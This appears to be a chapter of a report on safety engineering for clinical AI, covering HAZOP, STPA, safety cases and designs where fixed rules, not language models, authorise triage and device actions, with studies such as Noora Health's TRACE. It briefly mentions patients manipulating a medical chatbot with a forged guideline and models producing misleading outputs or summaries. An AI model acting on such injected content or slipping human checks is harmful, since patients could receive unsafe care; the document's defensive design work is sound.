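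The skill to judge a system's output includes knowing how that system tends to fail and being able to do the task without it. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* recommends that physicians set aside time to practise without AI. Such practice matters most for junior physicians, who might otherwise never learn to make the judgements they are supposed to check.

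Clinicians must be able to reject an output even on a busy shift. If accepting it takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, the design favours acceptance. Aiersilan's proposal to ask for a reason either way would make the effort more equal. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that clinicians must be able to continue safely when the system is unavailable, since a veto is of little use if the department cannot work without the software.

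Feedback is the hardest to provide because a missed error usually looks like a routine approval. A hospital can have specialists re-examine a random sample of approved outputs and tell reviewers what they missed. It can also plant known errors in a test queue, where they cannot reach a patient, and measure the share that reviewers catch. It should repeat the test after every model update, since a doctor who sees a few odd results in a week is unlikely to be able to tell whether the system is failing or the results are due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers, who can monitor results across thousands of patients, are better placed to detect such a failure.

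## How do safety engineers work out where authority should sit?

To choose a safeguard, safety engineers go through a process action by action and ask how each action could hurt a patient and who could prevent it. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) follows the steps of the process, while system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) follows control, meaning who can instruct whom and on what information. Experiments on reviewers can then show how well the chosen safeguard works.

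### HAZOP: what if this step goes wrong?

HAZOP is a method from the chemical industry in which a team writes down each step of a process and applies a fixed list of guidewords to it. *Embracing Machine Learning in Safety Assurance in Healthcare* (Jia, 2021) describes a software version with the guidewords omission, commission (something happens that should not), early, late and incorrect value. For each pairing of step and guideword, the analysts ask whether the deviation could really occur, what it would do to the patient and what might cause it. If the deviation is both credible and harmful, they write a requirement that makes it less likely or limits its effects.

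Suppose software recommends doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for a patient with sepsis. The guidewords turn up different problems in this one step:

- **Omission:** no recommendation appears, and the doctor loses time waiting for it.
- **Commission:** a recommendation appears for a patient who does not need the drug.
- **Late:** the dose suits the patient's condition an hour ago.
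- **Incorrect value:** the dose is far higher than the previous one.

Jia analysed a system of this kind and distinguished the hazard of the software recommending a sharp change in dose from the hazard of a patient receiving it. A doctor sets the final dose and a nurse gives it, so either could stop a bad recommendation from reaching the patient. Jia also derived safety requirements for the model and modified it, so that the doctor and nurse were not the only protection against a sudden change.

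The analysis has to cover the process that a hospital actually uses. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) examines the Paige Prostate Suite, software that marks suspicious tissue on digital biopsy slides and grades any cancer. The FDA authorised its detection module for use only after pathologists have made their own judgement. British and European approvals also let pathologists consult the module while they read the slide. The three NHS trusts in the study set it up that way, so their pathologists can see its answer before they have formed their own. A HAZOP of the American process would miss any hazard that this creates.

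Jia and colleagues mapped the local workflow before looking for hazards. They recommend drawing each hazard as a "bow tie", with its causes on the left, consequences on the right and the controls in between. The drawing makes it obvious when the same busy pathologist is the control on every line.

### STPA: who controls what, and on what information?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA to deal with accidents in which no component fails. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that the method models a system as a hierarchy of control because harm can arise from interactions among components that all work as designed. A controller in this hierarchy can be a program, a nurse or a committee.

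Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, set out the four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and a constraint that rules out each hazard.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows each controller, the actions it can take and the feedback it receives.
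3. For every control action, they ask when it would be unsafe. The four standard types are an action not given when needed, one given when it should not be, one given too early, too late or in the wrong order, and one that stops too soon or goes on too long.
4. They work out why a controller might do this. A common reason is that its picture of the situation, known as its process model, is wrong or out of date.

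### Example: an AI that renews blood-pressure prescriptions

The prescription refill service in this example is invented, though Doctronic is piloting refills in Utah. A patient who takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure requests more through an app. The AI reads the request and the medical record, then either renews the prescription or forwards the request to a prescriber. The losses to prevent are injury from untreated high blood pressure and injury from a tablet that has become unsafe for this patient.

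The control loop starts with the clinic's medical lead, who sets the renewal rules. Within those rules, the AI sends a prescription to the pharmacy. The pharmacist dispenses the tablets or refuses, the patient takes them, and the patient's blood pressure and blood chemistry change. Feedback travels back more slowly, and the AI can use it only once it reaches the record. The patient types in home readings, a laboratory returns blood test results, and hospitals send letters when they change a treatment.

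Suppose a hospital stops the tablet on Monday because the patient's kidneys are not working well. Its letter will reach the clinic on Thursday, within the agreed time. On Tuesday the patient requests the usual renewal. The record shows a current prescription and good readings, so the AI renews it, and the pharmacist dispenses what looks like a valid prescription. The patient resumes a drug the hospital had stopped, even though the software followed its rules and the letter was on time. The problem STPA exposes is that the AI can act before the information it needs arrives.

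| Type of unsafe action | What the AI does | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | It leaves a request unanswered because the record lists two different doses, and the patient runs out | The software passes any request still open after one working day to the duty prescriber. Only a prescriber may refuse a request |
| Wrongly given | It renews a tablet that a hospital has just stopped | The AI may renew only if the patient reports no hospital visit or change of medicine since the last renewal. Otherwise only a prescriber may renew |
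| Wrong timing | It renews on Tuesday, before Monday's blood test comes back with a dangerous potassium level | While a result is outstanding, only a prescriber may renew |
| Wrong duration | It authorises a year of tablets for a patient who is due a check in three months | The AI may authorise tablets only up to the date of the next check. Only a prescriber may move that date |

Each requirement specifies who may act, and none makes a clinician approve everything. The AI can still renew the routine cases, which are probably most of them.

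The requirements can also conflict. If the AI is not allowed to renew a prescription while a blood test is outstanding, and the laboratory is slow, the patient may run out of tablets, which is the hazard in the first row. The clinic could let the duty prescriber issue a week's supply, but then it needs a prescriber on duty. Analysts have to check each new requirement for hazards, as they did the original design.

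The last step of STPA, looking for causes, can show that a requirement is weak. The rule about hospital visits gives the patient a share of the decision, and someone who spent a night in an emergency department may answer no because they don't think of it as a hospital visit. A direct feed from the hospital would be safer. The limit on duration is easier to enforce because the prescribing system can reject any supply that runs past the check date. That removes the hazard by design, which is the kind of risk control ISO 14971 ranks highest. An instruction in the model's prompt would not remove the hazard, because the model might not follow it.

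The loop also has a level above the AI, where the vendor can replace the model. A matching requirement would prevent any new version from going live until the medical lead has seen test results and agreed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to AI tools that carry out safety analysis and found hazards at this level. For example, the tool's governing instructions could change between runs, or two documents could come from different model versions without anyone knowing.

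### STPA applied to a diagnostic AI

Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from medical images. Their control structure centres on a clinician, a diagnostic AI and an explanation module. The AI proposes a diagnosis and the module explains it. The clinician can ask for clarification, is supposed to verify the diagnosis and makes the final decision. The researchers left out faults in the AI's data and algorithm to concentrate on how the clinician and the software interact.

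They identified 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In some, the AI gives a misleading diagnosis or an unclear explanation. In others, the clinician accepts the output without checking it, or dismisses the AI altogether. From these they derived six guidelines for designers:

- make explanations clear and clinically relevant;
- show the system's status and its confidence;
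- let clinicians ask for further explanation;
- encourage clinicians to trust the system neither too much nor too little;
- point out when different explanations conflict;
- keep the mental workload low.

All six guidelines are about what the clinician sees and does on the screen, and none changes who may act. This is a narrower use of STPA than in the renewal example, where the requirements take some decisions away from the AI. It also leaves much of the burden on the clinician. One of the study's safety constraints is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, but it gives the clinician no means of meeting that goal. The prototype adds prompts and reminders, which work only if clinicians pay attention to them.

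The prototype also has a warning that the researchers could test without clinicians. Several techniques show which parts of an image influenced an AI's answer. If two of them highlight different areas, the explanation may be unreliable, and the software can prompt the clinician to look again. Hagiwara and colleagues tried this on 40 images of moles and melanomas. They measured overlap as the area both techniques highlighted divided by the area at least one highlighted, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

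The average overlap was 0.13. The researchers count 0.4 or less as low agreement. Given the variance they report (0.01), a warning set at 0.4 must appear on at least four in five images, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. The researchers' own example of a case that deserves a second look scores 0.363, well above the average. A second pair of techniques, which compare medical concepts instead of image areas, agreed more often, with an average similarity of 0.70 on a different scale.

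The test compared explanations with one another, not with the correct diagnosis, so it does not show that the AI is wrong more often when the explanations disagree. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that several techniques can make the same mistake. No clinicians took part, so nobody yet knows whether the guidelines improve decisions or only add more information to the screen. The researchers plan user studies.

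### What intensive care staff feared losing

STPA needs an accurate picture of how people work, which only the people doing the work may have. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that consulted them. The project examined pumps that deliver drugs into a vein and could one day adjust the dose themselves. The case for such pumps is good, since earlier studies found errors five times more likely when staff gave drugs intravenously than by other routes.

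*Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews held in 2019 with 26 people: 13 staff of an English NHS hospital, four of its former intensive care patients, five technology developers and four regulators. All of them discussed three levels of automation for the same hypothetical patient, a 68-year-old with diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin.

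| | Present practice | Automated pump | Autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before the infusion | A nurse checks about 70 pieces of information by hand | Barcodes; the pump starts by itself if they match | As for the automated pump |
| Choice of protocol | Clinical staff | Programmed in advance | The software, from the patient's record |
| Changes to the dose | The nurse, after reviewing blood sugar | The programmed protocol; the pump calls the nurse if known facts make it unsuitable | The pump, continuously, within preset limits |

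Staff worried that if the pump calculated doses and interpreted blood sugar, nurses might lose the skills they would need when it failed. They also worried about losing control, because an intensive care nurse often spends a whole shift with one patient and feels responsible for that patient's treatment. So they wanted a manual override and continuous feedback about what the pump was doing.

One nurse doubted that the pump would save time. Nurses adjust the present pumps while they assess the patient and talk to the family, so automation "would probably only free up seconds". A diagram of the control structure shows a dose change as a single control action, but it also brings the nurse to the bedside, where the nurse may notice that the patient looks worse. Automating the adjustment removes this source of feedback, and the designer would have to replace it, perhaps with scheduled bedside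 checks. The former patients had a related worry, as all four valued the company of nurses and one said that even a machine doing a good job would not replace it.

Another member of staff asked what the pump would do if it reached the top of its usual range and the patient's blood sugar still did not fall. It might keep raising the dose, or it might detect that something else was wrong. In STPA terms, the danger is an action that continues too long. A requirement could let the pump adjust the dose up to a fixed limit, make it call the nurse if blood sugar has not fallen after a set time, and leave any higher dose to a doctor. But the call has to stand out from other alarms, and intensive care staff can be exposed to more than 1,000 of them in a shift.

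Nurses also feared being blamed for decisions they no longer controlled. One wondered whether "the pump didn't tell me" would be an acceptable answer at an inquest, and added, "It's my pin number, it's still my patient," using the British term for a nurse's professional registration number. A design that lets the pump set the dose while the nurse remains accountable for it separates practical from formal authority.

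These interviews recorded what people at one hospital expected of a device that did not exist, before the pandemic and modern language models. They cannot show how often nurses would lose skills or miss a deteriorating patient. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a more recent qualitative study of critical care, supports the concern about control. It identified the staff's freedom to solve problems on the spot as a major strength, and warned that standardising work to suit AI could make it too rigid.

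The missing feedback is also a practical obstacle. To choose an insulin dose safely, a pump would need data on feeding, steroids and other drugs that affect blood sugar. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have connected their pumps to patients' electronic records. At the others, staff would have to enter this information, or an autonomous pump would have to work without it. The University of York project recommends analysing hazards across the whole clinical pathway, which exposes such gaps, and deliberately designing the handover between pump and clinician.

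### From requirements to a safety case

The rule that only a prescriber may renew a medication after a hospital visit doesn't protect patients unless the software enforces it. In a safety case, the clinic would explain why it believes the software does. Engineers usually start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. They also write down the assumptions the argument depends on.

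For the renewal service, one claim might be that the AI does not renew tablets that a hospital has stopped. The clinic could support it as follows:

- The software blocks renewals after a reported hospital visit. The evidence is a set of tests with invented patients.
- Prescribers deal with blocked requests within one working day. The evidence is a log of response times that includes holidays.
- Updates do not remove the block. The evidence is a repeat of the tests before each new version, signed by the medical lead.
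- Patients report hospital visits accurately. This is an assumption, and the clinic can check it against hospital records.

If the check finds that one patient in ten forgets to mention a visit, the argument fails even if the software has passed every test. The clinic then has to change the design or at least stop making the claim.

Machine learning makes such arguments harder because developers supply examples for the model to learn from instead of writing out the behaviour they want. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the six stages of the University of York's method for this problem, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). The renewal service might, for example, include a small model that flags messages about fainting, a possible sign that the dose is too high.

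1. **Scope:** the team states what the model does in the service and which hazard it affects, in this case a renewal for someone whose blood pressure is too low.
2. **Requirements:** the team turns the hazard into a measurable target, such as missing no more than one fainting message in 200.
3. **Data:** the team shows that the examples include the ways real patients describe fainting, such as "went all woozy and hit the floor".
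4. **Learning:** the team justifies its choice of model and training method.
5. **Verification:** testers who did not develop the model try it on messages that it has not seen.
6. **Deployment:** the team checks that the model still meets the target on the clinic's own system, and monitors it afterwards.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence for part of the safety case, and if a stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one. Another team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends fluids and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment for sepsis, where the right treatment is often uncertain.

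AMLAS covers only one component of the service. A developer could use it to show that the model flags fainting reliably without showing that a prescriber reads the flag. Paterson and colleagues therefore advise combining it with system-level guidance, such as York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) also argue for a whole-system approach in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. AMLAS is also mainly for traditional machine learning, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models. A developer who built the renewal service around a language model could use the structure of AMLAS but would need other ways to produce much of the evidence.

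In England, two standards divide this work between the manufacturers of health IT systems (DCB0129) and the hospitals, clinics and care providers that use them (DCB0160). According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Care organisations must assess and manage the risks of introducing and using the system. Jia and colleagues explain that DCB0160 also requires them to have a safety case. The division makes sense because the maker of the renewal service can test whether the block works, but only the clinic knows whether a prescriber is on duty on Sunday.

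The current standards date from 2018, and health bodies need only "have regard to" them. Parliament has since changed the general duty to "must comply" and allowed the standards to bind IT suppliers, but NHS England expects to use these powers for future revisions. NHS England also says the standards do not adequately address AI. In 11 focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers wanted to keep mandatory requirements but thought the current means of enforcing them were insufficient. A public consultation on changes closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*.

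### Hazards that nobody foresees

Both HAZOP and STPA depend on people to think of the hazards. HAZOP's guidewords help, but a team applies them only to the steps it has listed, and an STPA control diagram leaves out any controller the analysts do not know about. Hagiwara and colleagues concede that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, yet in the same sentence they claim that their scenarios "cover the full space of human-AI interaction failures" relevant to their workflow, which nothing in their study could establish.

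Paterson and colleagues mention an AI system for prostate cancer diagnosis that had gone through AMLAS but, once in use, revealed a hazard the team had not identified during design. The software could correctly flag a slide as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue. A pathologist who relied on the marked area might underestimate the cancer, while a test that counted correctly flagged slides would record a success. The discovery led the team to re-evaluate their analysis.

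The example supports the objection, but it also shows how the methods can cope with it. The original analysis recorded what the team had considered, so they could tell that the hazard was new and work out which claims it affected. Jia and colleagues similarly argue for repeating the analysis at each hospital, because a developer seeking approval cannot predict every way hospitals will use a product. This works only if pathologists report oddities and someone has the time and authority to act on the reports.

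General-purpose models are harder to analyse than a prostate tool with a single use, because patients can ask a chatbot about anything from a rash to a relative's insulin dose, and no team can go through every use. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes the method for the most advanced general models, but recommends starting with a pilot in a narrow context, in which one or two people analyse a single threat. This is a practical start, but it leaves most uses unexamined.

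Analysts can make more progress by listing the actions the software can take instead of the requests people might make. Patients can write anything to the renewal service, but the AI can only renew or forward. The four questions about unsafe actions therefore have a manageable number of answers, even if a general-purpose language model reads the messages. This advantage disappears if the AI can also write freely to patients, because any sentence could then be a clinical action.

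Analysts can find some hazards without predicting what the software will write. Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, recommended a daily calorie deficit. Probably nobody would have guessed that it would, but a diagram of who controlled the chatbot would have shown that the supplier could change its answers without the clinical team's approval.

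## Can fixed rules authorise actions while the model only proposes them?

A hazard analysis is easier when software can take only a few actions, as in the renewal service. Some designers go further and have fixed rules, rather than the language model, choose among those actions. The model first turns the patient's words into structured facts and may estimate the risk.

The best argument for this design is that models and rules are good at different things. People describe chest pain in hundreds of ways, and a language model can interpret most of them. Once the facts are known, a clinical guideline often specifies what to do, and ordinary code can follow it exactly. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the second point on lung cancer cases. A rule program and a language model each picked the applicable guideline scenario from the same patient facts. The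 program's choice matched the clinicians' treatment plans in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the model when its prompt included the guideline's entry rules word for word. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor worked examples raised the model's figure. However, the study tested only small models, and a strong current one would probably do much better.

Fixed rules would still have some advantages even if models followed guidelines perfectly. Clinicians can read a rule, correct it and know that the correction will apply to every later patient. Patients also can't change the rule through anything they type.

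### From message to action

Widal (2025), in *Toward a Failsafe Medical Triage Agent*, describes the design stage by stage. The paper is a proposal from the company Cara and contains no test results. It lists GPT-5.4 as a co-author and two other AI models as peer reviewers, and names no human reviewer.

The proposal uses this notation:

- *x* is the raw input, such as the patient's message, uploaded files and context.
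- *z* is the evidence, meaning the structured facts that the model extracts from *x*.
- *y* is the true urgency, which the software cannot observe, and *p*(*y* | *z*) is the estimated probability of each urgency level given the evidence.
- *u* is the uncertainty, including gaps in the sources and signs that the case is unlike those the system can handle.
- *P* is the policy, the approved set of rules.
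- *a* is the action.

The software calculates the action as

*a* = π(*z*, *p*(*y* | *z*), *u*, *P*)

where π is the program code that applies the rules.

The model's text is not one of those inputs, so if the model writes "this sounds like anxiety", that cannot keep the patient at home. In ChatGPT Health, by contrast, the model's text contained both the warning and the recommendation, and went straight to the user. The model in Widal's design still influences the action indirectly, because it supplies the evidence. If two messages lead to the same *z*, risk estimate and *u*, both patients get the same action, even if only one of them is having a heart attack.

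In the first stage, extraction, the software stores each fact with its source, the time, a confidence value and whether anyone has verified it. If a patient pastes in a forged guideline, the software can record that the patient sent it but cannot add it to *P*. This blocks the kind of manipulation that worked on Doctronic's public chatbot. The conceptual article *Three Generations of Healthcare IT* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) proposes similar records for clinicians' instructions. If a doctor says "repeat the complete blood count in two weeks", the model identifies the test and the interval, the record points to the exact words and the speaker, and ordinary code calculates the date.

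Danger-sign rules then check the evidence for combinations such as chest pain with shortness of breath, or for single signs such as severe bleeding. A match leads to emergency advice or escalation even if the model gives a 95% probability that the case is routine.

The code may choose from only six actions: self-care information, routine review, same-day review, an immediate call from the clinic, advice to go to an emergency department or call 911, and a handover to a person, which blocks everything else. A wrong fact can still lead the code to choose the wrong action.

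Before the action takes effect, a release check confirms, among other things, that every fact has a source, the danger-sign rules have run and the action is on the list. If any check fails, the software "fails closed", sending the case to human review or a safe escalation instead of carrying on.

Human review is a safe default only if someone is available to do it. If the chest-tightness message arrives on a Sunday night with no nurse on duty, the system has to tell the patient that nobody has read it and that chest pain may need an ambulance. The clinic also has to plan for a fault that blocks every message at once and overloads the review queue.

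The rules themselves need protection. Widal would load *P* from a file with a version number, the signer's identity and a checksum. The checksum is a code calculated from the file's contents, so it reveals any later edit. A new version could go live only after passing tests, including one for false reassurance. A similar signature requirement could have protected Tessa. But a signature only proves who approved a rule, and the rule could still be wrong.

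Widal's paper also contains two slips that a test would probably have exposed. It places the release check before the danger-sign rules, although the check is meant to confirm that those rules have run. Its decision formula also sends untrustworthy cases to human review before looking for danger signs. If programmers followed that order, a garbled message about crushing chest pain could wait in the review queue. Running the danger-sign rules first would fix both slips.

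### The chest-tightness message, twice

Suppose a clinic builds this system with a danger-sign rule, based on the NHS advice, that triggers emergency advice for chest pain that feels tight. A patient writes about "tightness in my chest since this morning".

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence (*z*) | Chest tightness, since this morning | Muscle stiffness, since this morning |
| Recorded source | The patient's message | The patient's message |
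| Danger-sign rule | Fires | Does not fire |
| Risk estimate | Overridden | Low |
| Release check | Passes | Passes |
| Action | Advice to call an ambulance | Self-care information |

In the first run, the patient receives emergency advice that a clinician wrote beforehand. Widal's own example rule would not have fired, because it requires both chest pain and shortness of breath, and this patient has not mentioned shortness of breath.

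In the second run, the model identifies the tightness but drops the word "chest", so the rule gives the wrong answer even though it is correct. Every later stage works as designed, but the release check confirms only that the fact has a source, not that the source supports it. A nurse who opened the link would see the mistake at once, but nobody has a reason to open it when the case is rated as self-care.

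The risk estimate cannot catch this error either. In Widal's notation it is *p*(*y* | *z*), so the software calculates it from "muscle stiffness" and not from the patient's message. The danger-sign rules and the risk model both depend on the same extraction, so they are not independent safeguards. A better second safeguard would check the message, *x*, directly. It could be as crude as a search for the word "chest", with any mismatch between the search and the extraction sent to a nurse.

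### Four ways to divide the work

Other designs separate the model from the rules at different points. *SymptomWise* (Henry, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool, and *Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for wound care. Gerlach and Fischer (2026) built a gateway between AI agents and hospital devices, described in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*. The framework by Zabolotnii and colleagues, which grades software's permissions by the evidence for its safety, also gives rules and models separate roles.

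| | What the model does | What fixed code does | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry and colleagues | Extracts symptoms; may explain the result | Ranks possible diagnoses | 42 written cases in child neurology: specialists' diagnosis ranked first in 71%, in the top five in 88% |
| Quadri and colleagues | Writes answers for the clinician | Routes questions, looks up the latest record, assigns a risk level by keyword, blocks banned phrases | Example workflows, without accuracy figures |
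| Gerlach and Fischer | Reads device data and proposes changes | Checks proposals and never carries them out | Simulated devices: no device operations; five models passed 414 of 420 task runs |
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Compares the rules' output with the patient's situation | Applies the core clinical logic | None |

SymptomWise gives the same ranking for the same symptoms, but its formula is a trade secret, so outsiders cannot check why one disease ranks above another. The software records each symptom as present or absent and has no separate value for symptoms nobody asked about. The test did not compare SymptomWise with a language model. The output is a list of diagnoses, so someone still has to decide what to do about them.

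In Medi-Gemma, the model and the rules are less separate than the system's description suggests. The model writes first, and the rules then search its text for words such as "pus" or "necrotic" to assign a risk level. The model also writes the code that calculates answers to statistical questions. Quadri and colleagues say that using code makes these answers exact, but the code can calculate the wrong quantity. The software also records missing wound measurements as 0.0, so an unmeasured wound looks like one that has closed and lowers any average that includes it.

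Zabolotnii and colleagues reverse the order, so that rules produce a result first and a model then compares it with the patient's history and recent messages. In the second run of the example, such a model might notice that the patient had written "chest". They also propose measuring the share of clinical situations that explicit rules cover, but have not yet done so for any system.

The device gateway gives the firmest guarantee. An AI agent can read data from a patient monitor or ventilator and propose, for example, an oxygen setting of 45%. If the value is in the allowed range and the device data are recent, the gateway marks the proposal as acceptable but does not execute it. Even a person's approval does not change the device. If the device's data change before the approval, the gateway rejects the proposal, so nobody can approve a setting based on an old reading. A counter recorded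 no attempted device operations in any test.

Some of the models' mistakes resembled those of ChatGPT Health. One model correctly wrote that no alarm was active, but in all three repetitions it set the field for an active alarm to "true". Software that read only that field would get the wrong status. A program with no language model passed all 28 tasks, so a hospital does not need a model for simple alarm checks. Gerlach and Fischer also point out that a model can still write a misleading summary. The gateway would stop the model from changing the ventilator, but it would not stop a nurse who believed the summary from doing so.

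### A rule engine in daily use

The most informative test comes from Noora Health, a non-profit whose nurses answer more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly from families in India who are expecting a baby or have a newborn. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation changed the software that flags emergencies for these nurses.

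The old version gave a language model a list of danger signs and let it decide. In the new version, TRACE, the model translates the message into English and identifies symptoms from a vocabulary of 184 that clinicians compiled, along with context such as the stage of pregnancy. A program then applies 231 rules written by the clinical team. For example, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

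The team compared the two versions on 427 real messages, 147 of which clinicians had labelled as emergencies. They also tested a third version, in which the model received the new rules in its prompt and made the decision itself. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

| Who decides | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with a list of danger signs | 83 (56.5%) | 44 |
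| The model, with the written rules | 123 (83.7%) | 87 |
| The rule program, using the model's extracted facts | 119 (81.0%) | 73 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the rules down. Before that, the clinicians' decision process existed only in their training and experience, so the model had to infer it. Taking the decision away from the model made no clear difference to accuracy, since the small gap between the last two rows could be chance.

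Separating the rules from the model made errors easier to trace. In one false alarm, a woman asked what to do if there was swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model recorded that she herself had difficulty breathing. The rules were correct, so the engineers had to fix the extraction. In another, a rule treated any prolonged bleeding after birth as an emergency, and the clinicians needed to narrow it. They can now change a rule without rerunning a costly evaluation of the model, and have added 48 rules since the launch in June 2026. However, each message costs about 1.5 times as much to process as when the model applies the rules itself.

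TRACE has since processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them as emergencies. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as unnecessary, which may underestimate the false alarms. In the test, 38% of flags were false alarms, and emergencies are probably rarer in everyday messages, which should raise that share. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes when they correct the software. The finding that missed emergencies did not increase also depends on nurses noticing and reporting them. Nurses make the final decision and also answer the routine questions, so they may still catch an emergency that TRACE misses, though perhaps later. A trial of the whole service's effect on patients is still to come.

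### Wrong and missing facts

One possible criticism of the design is that it depends on extraction, and Lu and colleagues measured this dependence. Their rules picked the clinicians' scenario in 67.0% of cases when given structured facts and a cancer stage calculated by code, but the same rules did so in 24.7% of cases when given a free-text profile and the model's own guess at the stage.

Extraction can also turn a fact into its opposite. *NSIDDx* (2026), which describes a diagnostic aid for places with few medical resources, reports 26 cases in which a symptom the patient had explicitly denied was counted as present. Simple fixes can hide real danger signs. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot whose emergency rules ignore a danger sign if "not" or a similar word appears in the 50 characters before it. This check works for "I do not have heavy bleeding",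 but it would also suppress the rule for "I could not sleep because of heavy bleeding". The chatbot has later checks that might catch the second message.

Linking each fact in a summary to its source exposes invented facts but not omitted ones, such as a missing penicillin allergy. *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) therefore argues that omissions will often go undetected. Having a second model check the summary may not solve this, because *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that models checking clinical notes tend to overlook what is missing.

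Defenders can reply that people also supply rules with poor information. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* explains that in the Netherlands, a nurse who takes an out-of-hours call picks one of 56 starting complaints and answers about five questions, and software then sets the urgency. A caller with chest tightness and shortness of breath could fit more than one complaint. In *Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score for telephone triage*, Manten, Melessen and colleagues (2026) analysed 280 such calls about chest pain, and in half of them nobody had recorded the type of pain.

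Software can handle such gaps better if it stores "unknown" as a separate value. A rule can then require a question, such as whether the patient is short of breath, before allowing advice to stay at home. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which is not about medicine, traces a wrongly authorised action to a voting step that let definite answers outvote an "unknown". This safeguard would not have helped in the second run of the chest-tightness example, because the extractor recorded a definite but wrong fact.

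### Symptoms without a rule

No clinical team can write a rule for everything patients report. One woman told Noora Health that her planned operation date had passed and she had completed nine months of pregnancy. TRACE did not flag her message because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. Another woman reported a blood pressure of 167, but the relevant rule covered only women already registered as high-risk. Clinicians can fix both gaps, but only after someone finds them.

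Jha and colleagues' results suggest how large such gaps can be. Their chatbot first screens each message using rules and a measure of similarity to known emergencies. If a message passes, a language model drafts an answer, and a second check looks for signs of high risk in the draft. The team tested the chatbot on 450 messages, of which 270 described a problem that needed same-day or emergency care. It caught 239 of the 270 and raised 24 false alarms. Of these 263 escalations, only 103 came from the first screen and 160 came from the second check. Even if those 160 included every false alarm, the second check caught 136 urgent messages that the first screen had let through.

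This supports a less strict version of the design, in which the model may raise the urgency but never lower it. The rules still guarantee a minimum response to known danger signs, and the model's broader medical knowledge can add to it. A manipulated model could cause unnecessary alarms but could not cancel a real one, provided the rules had the right facts. False alarms would still worry patients and use up staff time.

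Language models may also make rules easier to write. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 draft the code for their guideline rules, then audited, tested and revised it before the experiment. This gives language models a role in writing the rules as well as in proposing actions. Any mistake in the code that reviewers miss will affect every patient to whom the rule applies.

### Outdated rules and overcautious ones

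A rule can produce consistent results and still be badly chosen. According to *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score*, the Dutch chest-pain protocol was based on expert consensus and was not validated before its introduction. Manten and colleagues found that it rated 231 of their 280 callers as urgent. These included 35 of the 36 who died or needed urgent hospital care for a cause linked to the pain, but the other 196 had no such event.

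In October 2024, a revised protocol replaced it. When Manten and colleagues applied the new version to the same callers, it rated only 94 of them as urgent and missed 22 of the 36 serious cases.

| Version of the protocol | Callers rated urgent (of 280) | Serious cases missed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| In use during the study | 231 | 1 |
| Revised, October 2024 | 94 | 22 |

The revised version may perform better than measured. Some of its questions were not in the old protocol, so nobody had asked these callers about those symptoms, and the researchers counted unrecorded symptoms as absent. Callers in the study also had more typical symptoms than the callers left out. But the revision was based on a decision tree that nobody had validated on other patients, and Manten and colleagues call for further evaluation.

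The comparison also supports the case for fixed rules, because researchers can run a new version of explicit rules on old cases and see which condition caused each miss. A hospital can also rerun old cases through a new language model, but it cannot trace a changed answer to a specific line. A new version of a protected rule set should therefore have to pass a test on old cases before anyone signs it.

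Over-referral is partly deliberate. Manten and colleagues consider the old protocol's caution appropriate for telephone triage. A nurse can depart from the protocol after consulting a doctor, whereas a patient alone with a chatbot gets the rule's answer unchanged. If four callers in five receive emergency advice, some may stop taking it seriously.

### A fair comparison with a strong model

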